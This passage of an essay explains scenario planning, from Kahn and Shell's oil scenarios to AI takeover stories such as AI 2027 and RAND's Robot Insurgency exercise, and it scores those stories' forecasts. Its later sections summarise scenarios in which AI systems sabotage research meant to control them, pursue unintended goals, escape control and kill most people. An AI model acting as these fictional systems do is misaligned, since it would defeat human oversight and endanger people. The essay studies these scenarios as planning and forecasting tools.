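# Scenario Planning and AI Takeover Stories

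## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by writing several contrasting accounts of how events might go, then checking their plans or assumptions against all of them. Military analysts in the United States and public planners in France developed the method in the 1950s, and large companies took it up in the 1970s. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar accounts, many about AI systems taking control from people. Readers disagree about whether these stories are predictions, partly because people use the word "scenario" for several kinds of work with different aims.

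In her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% probability to "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year. She defined this as a population of AI systems running outside the control of any person or organisation, and able to withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture it. Her forecast can be checked at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026, because by then the event will either have happened or not.

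*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers and had to advise on the response to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents under no one's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China called for military moves in the Taiwan Strait, while a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they could not do both. RAND set the story in late 2025 and early 2026. No such attack happened in those months,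 but that doesn't make the exercise wrong, because it wasn't predicting one.

### The basic terms

A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score against events. Cotra's 0.5% is an example. **Prediction** is the looser everyday word for any statement that something will happen. "AI will take over some day" is a prediction, but nobody can score it because it sets no deadline.

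Scoring a probability takes more than one event. If no AI system escapes control by New Year, 0.5% will look fine, but so would 0.01% or 3%. Forecasters therefore judge themselves over many claims. Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI would probably master during 2026, put about 80% on each, and so expected to be right about four of the five. The practice can be humbling. Looking back at her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, where the organisers of the forecasting survey counted $30.5 billion. (She suspects that their starting figure was too low, which would make her miss smaller.)

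A **scenario** is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, written to inform a decision and normally one of a set. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, examined how far specialists agree on what the word means. They searched a library of publications going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept 77 definitions out of 405 hits, and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared 85 times, far more often than "description", "possible" and "plausible". They combined the clusters of words into a composite definition, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible narrative about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. They concluded that, despite frequent complaints in the field, there is hardly any confusion over the term.

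The agreement among the 77 definitions seems overstated. "Plausible" occurs 19 times and "set" 13 times, so most of the definitions contain neither word, and some of the agreement comes from pooling them. Spaniol and Rowland also discarded every statement of what scenarios are not. The planner Kees van der Heijden had written that scenarios are "perception devices" and not "quasi-forecasts", and they kept only the first phrase. This procedure was bound to remove the contrast with forecasting, which some planners consider central.

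A **scenario set** is a group of scenarios about the same question, deliberately written to differ from one another. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small number of contrasting futures, with no attempt to predict which will happen. The scenarios in a set are alternatives, and a planner who has prepared for only one can see what harm the others would do. Girven reports that the RAND team has run 52 sessions using nine different crises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across intellectual work. Those nine seem to be a collection rather than a set, since two of the crises could presumably happen in the same year.

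A **takeover scenario** is a story in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, or attempt to. Robot Insurgency describes an attempt. Cotra's 0.5% is a forecast, but it rests on a very short takeover scenario: AI comes to do all of AI research by the middle of the year, improves itself until it far surpasses people, and, if it is trying to evade control, acquires an industrial base and defends it with advanced weapons. The number would have little support without that scenario, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to count and a forecaster has to think through how one might happen. Scenario writing and forecasting are distinct, but people who do one usually end up doing some of the other.

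### Kahn, Berger and the companies

The word comes from the theatre. Spaniol and Rowland recount that in the Italian *commedia dell'arte*, a scenario was a working document for the people putting on the show, containing the plot and backstage instructions on props and scene changes. Hollywood later used the word for film scripts. Herman Kahn, who joined RAND in 1947, brought it into military planning. According to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*, it hardly mattered that he was not a soldier, because nobody had ever fought the kind of nuclear war that the US Air Force was preparing for and theory had to take the place of experience. Kahn worked through imagined wars step by step. The humorist Leo Rosten proposed calling these stories scenarios, apparently because "screenplay" lacked dignity. Kahn is said to have liked the name because it emphasized making a story rather than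 forecasting.

War-gamers had also begun to say "scenario" where they used to say "general situation", as McHugh noted in a 1966 US Naval War College report cited by the website OPAnalytics. A year later, Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events", and by 1968 a RAND author named Brown was complaining that specialists in each field insisted on their own definition. Kahn himself did not sharply separate scenarios from forecasts. According to Farsight, the Hudson Institute, which he founded in 1961, became known for using scenario planning to forecast trends.

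In France in the late 1950s, Gaston Berger developed a separate approach for public policy, which he called *la prospective*. Kahn had asked how a catastrophe might come about, while Berger asked what future a society should choose and how it could get there.

Companies followed in the 1970s, most famously the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work. In its own account, *Scenario planning*, the Californian research institute SRI says it was among the first to formalise the technique for business and that Shell, ARCO and DuPont used its approach. Shell's version then spread very widely. Bishop and colleagues found this regrettable in *The current state of scenario development* (2007), writing that most practitioners did not know that more than two dozen techniques existed.

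### What the three schools ask of a story

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sorted this abundance into three schools, and most later writers have followed them. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, labels the schools by what their members care about: plausibility, preference or probability. (She also mentions a count of ten schools, several of them variants of these.)

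The Shell approach belongs to the intuitive logics school, which judges scenarios by their plausibility. A group, usually of managers, discusses the political, economic, technological and other external forces acting on its organisation, then writes several stories in which those forces work out differently. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as exploring the "limits of possibility" without regard to probability. Each story is tested by asking whether each event could lead to the next. Calling a scenario plausible means judging that it could happen, given present knowledge, without saying how likely it is.

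The quality of a plausibility judgement depends on the people making it. Wright and colleagues call plausibility "socially-negotiated", and Chermack and colleagues summarise a case in which the negotiation went badly. After a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005, a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, though SpaceX has been flying NASA astronauts since 2020. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its accustomed role. The account comes partly from an insider with three decades' experience and covers a single organisation, but it shows how easily people can dismiss a future as implausible because they don't want it. Some futurists instead favour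 scenarios that seem implausible. Crawford cites Schultz, who considers "crazy futures" the most useful of all.

Practitioners of la prospective, the school based on preference, ask which future the participants want and what would have to happen for them to reach it. Applied to AI, the story might start from a world in which people still direct very capable systems, and the writers would then work out how people could get there. Crawford classes the school by preference alone, while Wright and colleagues say that its users also look for the most probable scenarios with quantitative tools. Both descriptions are partly true, since Michel Godet, who expanded the school from the 1970s, added a good deal of calculation to Berger's philosophy.

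The third school has the ungainly name of probabilistic modified trends and combines two techniques. In trend-impact analysis, the analyst extends a historical curve into the future, lists events that could bend it, and gives each event a probability and a size of effect. Cross-impact analysis deals with the influence of events on one another: if A happens, how much likelier does B become? The estimates have to fit together, because

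P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A).

Cotra's forecasts can illustrate cross-impact analysis, though she did not present them as one. She gave 10% to the near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and 0.5% to unrecoverable loss of control, and she thought the danger came overwhelmingly through automation. The second term on the right is then close to zero, so the probability of losing control *given* automation is about 0.5 divided by 10, or 5%. A reader who accepts her 10% but believes loss of control is nearly certain once AI can do its own research cannot also accept her 0.5%. Intuitive logics has no comparable way to expose such a contradiction, because its users do not estimate probabilities. People disagree about whether takeover stories need such numbers.

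### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Scenarios can be sorted by school, or tradition of method. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts them more simply, by the question the user wants answered.

- *What will happen?* This calls for a predictive scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, as their "best guess", in the words that Manuel's forum post of *AI 2027* reproduces.
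- *What can happen?* This calls for an exploratory scenario, such as Robot Insurgency.
- *How can we reach a given target?* This calls for a normative scenario, for example a story that starts in 2040 with people safely in charge of advanced AI and works back to the treaties and tests that got them there.

Crawford found that some authors use "normative" for any scenario shaped by its writers' values, while others use it for scenarios with probable or preferred outcomes. For takeover stories, the relevant sense is the narrow one, in which a normative scenario describes a wanted outcome and a path to it.

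Börjeson and colleagues include predictive work among scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, though they concede that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call it a scenario. On this broad usage, replying to a critic that "it's a scenario, not a forecast" doesn't answer the criticism, since a text can be both if it tells a story containing dated claims that anyone can score. How a text is used matters as well as what its writers intended. An emergency-planning office that tests its procedures against *AI 2027* is treating a predictive scenario as an exploratory one, and may learn something even if it thinks the dates are wrong.

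Writers of takeover scenarios also face the specificity dilemma. Nobody can test a vague story, but if they name the company, the month and the weapon, the story as a whole becomes improbable and critics can dispute each detail. The experience of scenario planners may help, because they have spent decades working with detailed stories that they do not expect to come true.

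## What did Shell do with its scenarios?

Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell wrote the most famous scenarios in business, which described an oil crisis shortly before the real one of October 1973. Wack, a French economist, described the work in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, counts them among the most cited texts in the field, but few researchers have followed them up with empirical work. Much of what planners believe about the method therefore rests on Wack's account of a single company.

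Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios*, the first of the two articles, that managers come to rely on forecasts because they are mostly right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and it usually does. But their forecasts fail at turning points, when a whole strategy may be at stake. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

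Since 1965 Shell had planned with a computerised system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. Studies with longer horizons found that demand was growing so fast that the world would soon depend on the Middle East for extra oil, which the producing countries had good reasons not to pump. Power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Wack did not think better forecasters would help, because past behaviour no longer pointed to a single future. In 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside the old system.

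### Four scenarios that changed nothing

Wack had already experimented with scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. Nobody knew how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, or whether the French government would loosen its control of the oil market. Combining two possibilities for each question produced four scenarios. They were tidy but of little use to managers, who learned only that two obvious uncertainties could go either way.

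The first set of scenarios for Shell's top management, in 1971, did no better. One continued the existing plan. In another, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their take after negotiations due in 1975. In a third, economic growth halved, and in the last, demand shifted from oil to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was consistent, but the managers could not use them to decide anything. Wack observed that many companies give up at this point and blame their executives for being unable to cope with uncertainty.

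He thought this was unfair to Shell's executives, who regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they had geological theory and similar rock formations to compare, but the scenarios gave them raw uncertainty and no basis for judging it.

### Rain on the upper Ganges

Wack's remedy was to separate what was uncertain from what only looked uncertain. A **predetermined element** is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A **critical uncertainty** is a factor that matters greatly to the decision and could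 go either way. Wack wanted planners to give both equal attention.

Wack's team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by studying what each of the main actors would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then begin to fall, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode its savings. Indonesia needed the money but didn't have enough oil. No country had both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them as fast as the West wished. Meanwhile, Japan's demand was rising by about 20% a year, and American oil production had already peaked.

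The planners concluded that a squeeze on supply was coming whatever Shell did. They did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise, or how governments would respond.

### The three miracles

In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil ran short around 1975, and the three stories differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. Most of Shell was still planning to drill, build refineries, order tankers and sell more oil, so Wack's team wrote the B family to see what would have to happen for that outlook to be right. One B scenario needed ten years of low economic growth, which the planners thought no government would tolerate. Another assumed that the world would muddle through, and Wack admitted that he could not rationally justify it.

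In the remaining one, B3, demand kept growing and there was enough oil to meet it. The planners called it the three-miracles scenario because three very unlikely things had to happen together.

- *Exploration had to succeed almost everywhere.* By 1985 the world would need 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.
- *The producing countries had to cooperate.* They would run down their reserves to suit their customers, even where they had no use for the income.
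- *Nothing could go wrong.* There would be no spare capacity, so the plan could not survive a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand.

Shell's scenario team distrusted probabilities, but its best-known argument started from one. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province. Wack gave no combined figure, but if three provinces all had to succeed and their chances were independent, the combined chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. With five provinces it would be about 0.2%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because real provinces are not independent. A better drilling technique, for example, would help in all of them.

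B3 was persuasive because it described the future that Shell was already building for. Shell's plan needed each miracle, so a manager who doubted one had to doubt the plan. Someone writing about AI could test the assumption that people will keep control by default in the same way, by listing everything that would have to go right. The list would persuade only readers who agreed that its items were unlikely. Wack had geologists' estimates for his first miracle, but he based the second on his reading of other governments' interests.

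### Changing the managers' minds

After the presentation, top management adopted scenario planning for the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But in the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

He explained this by saying that every manager acts on a mental model of the world, which he called the manager's **microcosm**. A manager has good judgement when this model matches the real world, the macrocosm. A manager who assumes that demand will grow steadily will keep ordering tankers even after reading an excellent report on the coming shortage. Wack decided that his scenarios had to change the manager's model, and that a scenario which didn't would be "like water on a stone".

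Wack's team therefore treated the disruption as the expected future in its 1973 scenarios. For optimists, it included two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the crisis by five and fifteen years. That was roughly how long it took to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off, so managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. The team also explained what the crisis would mean for each part of the business. It told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that theirs would become a low-growth industry.

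Wack aimed to change minds, which is a service only if the planners are right. Ted Newland, who had begun Shell's long-term studies, described the job as "trying to manipulate people into being open-minded" in an interview for *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013). *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) describes a fairly literal example of this manipulation. At a retreat in a monastery in Lurs, France, Wack and Newland deliberately frustrated senior executives for four or five days, believing this would make them receptive. The executives came away most interested in the crisis scenario.

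### How much credit do the scenarios deserve?

The planners correctly expected oil prices to rise, but they got the date and size wrong. They expected the shock around 1975, and it came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies over Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War. Jefferson, who joined Shell as its chief economist in January 1974, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. The actual price rose within weeks from about $2.50 to $11, according to Shell's anniversary book, *40 Years of Shell Scenarios*.

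*The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, gives a more flattering number, saying that the planners warned of prices as high as $10. Both accounts may be true. Jefferson recalls privately giving Shell's chairman, Sir David Barran, a guess of $10 to $12, and Turnbull found that Barran warned the British government in 1971 of prices in the range that its own think-tank later used, with $9 as the worst case. People at Shell seem to have been giving higher numbers than the planners were willing to print.

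Even the image of "the rapids", in which Shell is a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, may have come a year after the oil embargo. Wack places it in the scenarios of 1973, but Jefferson dates it to a scenario book of October 1974 and credits a colleague, Gareth Price.

Shell certainly made some preparations beforehand. It had begun to diversify in 1967, and by 1973 it had invested in coal, nuclear fuel and mining. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that the investments in coal and nuclear power resulted directly from the work of Newland and his colleagues. One of them was a half share in an American reactor business. Jefferson calls it costly, and Shell gave it up in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. So one of the clearest cases of a scenario leading to a decision is a bad investment. Kleiner also mentions "mundane frugalities"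 that Shell brought back in 1972 and early 1973, which probably did more good.

After the shock, Shell gave its national companies more freedom in how they responded, because the crisis hit each country differently. Wack believed this helped Shell adjust faster than its rivals. By Shell's own estimate, it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and installations or not replacing them. This fits Jefferson's recollection that the planners mainly cooled "ill-founded optimism for heavy investment". In 1981, for instance, he used a scenario called Hard Times to talk Shell's European refiners out of expanding.

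The record after 1973 is also mixed. Shell says that scenarios helped it to anticipate the second oil shock, in 1979. Jefferson writes that Wack and Newland were "incorrigible optimists" who took too little notice of the risks in the Middle East, and that only one colleague supported Jefferson's own hunch, in 1976, that the Shah of Iran would fall. Jefferson has an old grievance, and people remember their correct hunches better than their wrong ones. But the June 1978 scenario book did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia.

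Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. Although they had reason to defend the team's reputation, they concluded that there are "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, including the oil crisis. They think scenarios about a particular project or country directly improved decisions, while the global ones helped only indirectly. Turnbull adds that other oil companies, including BP, also warned governments of trouble. He cites the historian Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that Wack's scenarios had much effect on Shell's operations and thinks skilled publicity later made Wack's reputation. Turnbull agrees about the publicity but concludes from Wack's papers that his work did influence the company.

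On this evidence, the scenarios changed what Shell's managers talked about and some of what they built. It is much harder to tell whether the scenarios made Shell richer. Kleiner points out that Shell rose from a weak position to become one of the industry's two leaders, but the other was Exxon, and nobody can know how Shell would have done in the 1970s without a scenario team. Controlled studies of scenario planning are a better way to measure its effects.

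### Scenarios for people outside Shell

Wack wrote as though the audience were Shell's own managers, but the historian Jenny Andersson went through his papers in Oxford and found a wider purpose. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) argues that Shell used scenarios to answer two groups who said that oil was limited. One was the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which wanted the price to reflect that oil would run out. The other was the Club of Rome, which sponsored *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to argue that the planet could not support endless growth. Together they threatened Shell with nationalisation abroad and regulation at home. A computer model of fixed resources tends to lead to the conclusion that growth must stop, whereas a story can include new inventions and changed values, so Shell could use one to picture a future beyond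 the limits.

Andersson sees the same contrast throughout the scenarios. An early exercise, which drew on work at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, contrasted a "Belle Epoque" of free trade, continued growth and powerful multinational companies with a "World of Internal Contradictions", in which governments took charge and the oil companies declined. Shell concluded from such stories that it needed better relations with governments and that it might exploit the different interests of OPEC's members, some of which needed money much more than others. By 1979 the planners were writing about how to calm public opposition to large industrial projects by involving people early.

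Turnbull follows one of these efforts into the British government. Shell wanted consuming countries to save energy because lower demand would weaken OPEC and make heavy-handed regulation less likely. Victor Rothschild, recently retired as Shell's research director, ran Prime Minister Edward Heath's think-tank, and several of his staff came from oil companies. In May 1973 the think-tank produced its own three scenarios, named Easy, Scarce and Crisis. The trade department expected oil prices to fall, but the think-tank's forecasts were far gloomier and far closer to what happened. Shell still had trouble getting officials' attention. When Davidson presented its ideas in Whitehall that December, in the middle of the crisis, the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

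There is strong evidence that Shell took its scenarios to governments and had an interest in what they concluded. Andersson's claim that the scenarios' *main* role was to project a future beyond limits is harder to establish. Jefferson recalls that most of the team found the Belle Epoque unconvincing and thought the gloomier story more realistic, which would be strange if their main task was to advertise the Belle Epoque. A scenario can also be correct while serving its author's interests. It was useful for Britain to hear about the oil shortage, even though the warning came from a company that had already chosen its preferred remedy. Readers of AI scenarios can likewise ask who wrote the story and which policy its ending favours.

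### Before applying this to AI

Scenario planning was workable at Shell because the planners had a known client, the client had real options, and the forces in the scenarios came from outside the client. Anyone who wants to use the method for AI takeover should check whether the same conditions hold.

Ged Davis, who led the team from 1999 to 2003, told Wilkinson and Kupers that every successful scenario starts from the "client's dilemmas and needs". Shell learned this in the 1980s, when top managers largely ignored the scenarios, partly, some said, because the team had stopped listening to them. A later head of the team, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews with executives, each lasting three or four hours. A writer who publishes a takeover story online can't tailor it to one client's needs, because its readers might include a senator, a chip manufacturer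 and a worried student, who face different decisions. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer, since its players had a defined job and a president to advise.

A client also needs options to choose between. Shell could postpone a refinery, sell surplus oil or give its national companies more freedom. Wack gave more weight to such options towards the end of his career. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of his ideas by Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, lists among its lessons that scenarios must connect to strategy and options "at a minimum". A government reading about AI takeover can require safety tests or prepare to shut down data centres, but most private readers have very few options. Even a vivid story has not done what Wack wanted if it leaves them frightened with nothing to decide.

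An AI developer meets both of these conditions but not the remaining one. Scenario planners normally describe changes that reach an organisation from outside, and *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) still presents the method in terms of external forces. Shell's situation fitted this fairly well. It could not give Saudi Arabia a use for more money, and cancelling a refinery would not have hastened or delayed the embargo. A company that trains the most capable AI systems, however, helps to cause the changes it is forecasting. Cotra's short takeover scenario begins when AI takes over AI research. A hospital or a small country can treat that as predetermined and prepare for the consequences. If a leading developer treats it as predetermined, and prepares by automating its own research before its rivals do, it makes those consequences arrive sooner.

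Shell had some influence over the events in its scenarios, since the big oil companies had negotiated the 1971 price rises with OPEC. But Shell was only one party to a bargain among many companies and states, whereas an AI developer decides what to train, what to release and how much of its research to automate. A developer's scenarios would have to treat those decisions as uncertain, and at least one scenario should show what happens if the company slows down.

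## Are the best-known AI takeover stories forecasts or scenarios?

Shell's planners could explain the purpose of a scenario to managers in person, but people who publish takeover stories online have only a foreword, which many readers skip. Four well-known stories had quite different purposes, and how to judge each one fairly depends on what its writers were trying to do.

| Story | What its writers wanted to do | Fair standard |
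|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Predict events as accurately as a detailed story allows | Accuracy |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | Recommend a policy by showing it at work | Feasibility |
| The story of Sable, in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Make an argument about superintelligent AI easier to picture | Illustration |
| "What failure looks like" (2019), by Paul Christiano | Correct a misleading picture of AI catastrophe | Usefulness |

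In the foreword to *AI 2027*, the non-profit AI Futures Project wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and added that the story was not a recommendation. The team's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* later called it "a descriptive forecast". Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, described looser aims in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They also wanted to fill a gap, because people often said that AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked through how, and they hoped a story would reach a wider audience than an abstract argument. These aims can conflict, since the most likely course of events may not make a story that people will finish.

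### How the team wrote AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2027 the systems come close to fully automating programming, and China steals the leading model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Later that year OpenBrain's staff see signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. By December there is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

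Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them livelier. "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging," Lifland told a *New York Times* columnist, whose article also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

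On the podcast, Lifland explained a statistical problem with writing forward one step at a time. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story made only of likely steps will therefore probably be calmer than the real future. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should have included more surprises, though each one gives critics an easy target.

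The authors believed some parts of the story much more than others. They gave their best guess on the large questions: when AI research takes off, how far the government gets involved, and whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. They filled in the rest because a story needs details. For example, the AI comes to value power and other things that help with almost any goal as ends in themselves. This was their leading hypothesis, but they thought it was probably wrong, and Lifland recalled giving it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

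### Why the forecast has two endings

In the ending they wrote first, the committee votes to keep racing. The AI designs its successor to serve its own goals, governments hand it more and more decisions, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AI systems into one, without realising that both are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down and OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and it works.

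The authors considered the race ending likelier, so a pure forecast could have included only that one. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to show what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They wanted the hopeful ending to hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they could not come up with believable international politics that would allow so long a pause. In the published version, a few months happen to be enough. Wack's team had made a similar discovery when it wrote out the future Shell was counting on, the "three miracles" scenario, and found how much luck it needed.

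The race ending is also grimmer than some of its authors expected. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and recalls that many of the others were close to 50% when they wrote the story. They also hadn't thought much about why the AI waits until 2030. They were more confident that, if events went as in the story, people would have lost control for good by the end of 2027. Yet in the introduction to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project writes that *AI 2027* "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Scoring the takeover itself requires knowing whether the authors were predicting that people would lose control or that they would die, and the authors have given both impressions.

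### Why 2027?

AI 2027 takes the year in its title from its authors' mode, the single most likely year, not their median, the date by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. If someone gave 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and less to each later year, 2027 would be the most likely year but would still have an 80% chance of being wrong.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing. They didn't move the story to a later year when his median changed because rewriting it would have taken a great deal of work.

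Their medians have moved a lot since. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had slipped to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, but they then began to move earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. By August, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

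In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's 2025 schedule had put its arrival in the middle of 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but these forecasts have moved by two years in each direction, so nobody should rely heavily on any one date.

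### How have the dated claims held up?

The AI Futures Project has done most of the checking of its own story, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which it published in February 2026, compares 15 numerical predictions with events and concludes that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives 32 months after the story's publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months, until about May 2029.

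The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. If each counts equally the mean is 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power. The authors therefore averaged within each category first, and so led with a figure that was less flattering to them. The individual results varied widely:

- *Programming tests.* The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
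- *Revenue.* OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- *The race between companies.* OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. The authors put the real lead at two months at most.

They also admitted that some of their successes were easy. For instance, their description of how companies train AI models was already true when they published it.

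In August they raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. According to the same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was mostly a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. Some of the improvement since February may come from their decision to drop the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which presumably included the miss on SWE-bench.

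Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if that is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months *ahead* of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

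This evidence is weaker than the revenue figures because it combines a rough estimate for one company with a guess about causes. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. But the evidence bears directly on whether AI speeds up AI research, which the rest of the story depends on. Revenue and test scores are only indirect signs of that speed-up.

Outsiders have judged *AI 2027* fairly favorably. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found *AI 2027* among the most accurate. His assessment of the overall pace isn't independent, because it relies on the *AI 2027* team's own August grading, but he compared the revenue figures himself. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic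 was earning about $65 billion. Many people had considered the story extreme, but its revenue forecast was too low. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models in 2025 and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

A few more claims can be checked at the end of December. In the story, the stock market rises 30% during 2026, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington.

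None of this tests the takeover part of the story. The authors considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about the speed of progress, but a weaker reason to believe them about what a superintelligent AI would want, because they have no comparable record there.

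### Is it a story dressed up as a forecast?

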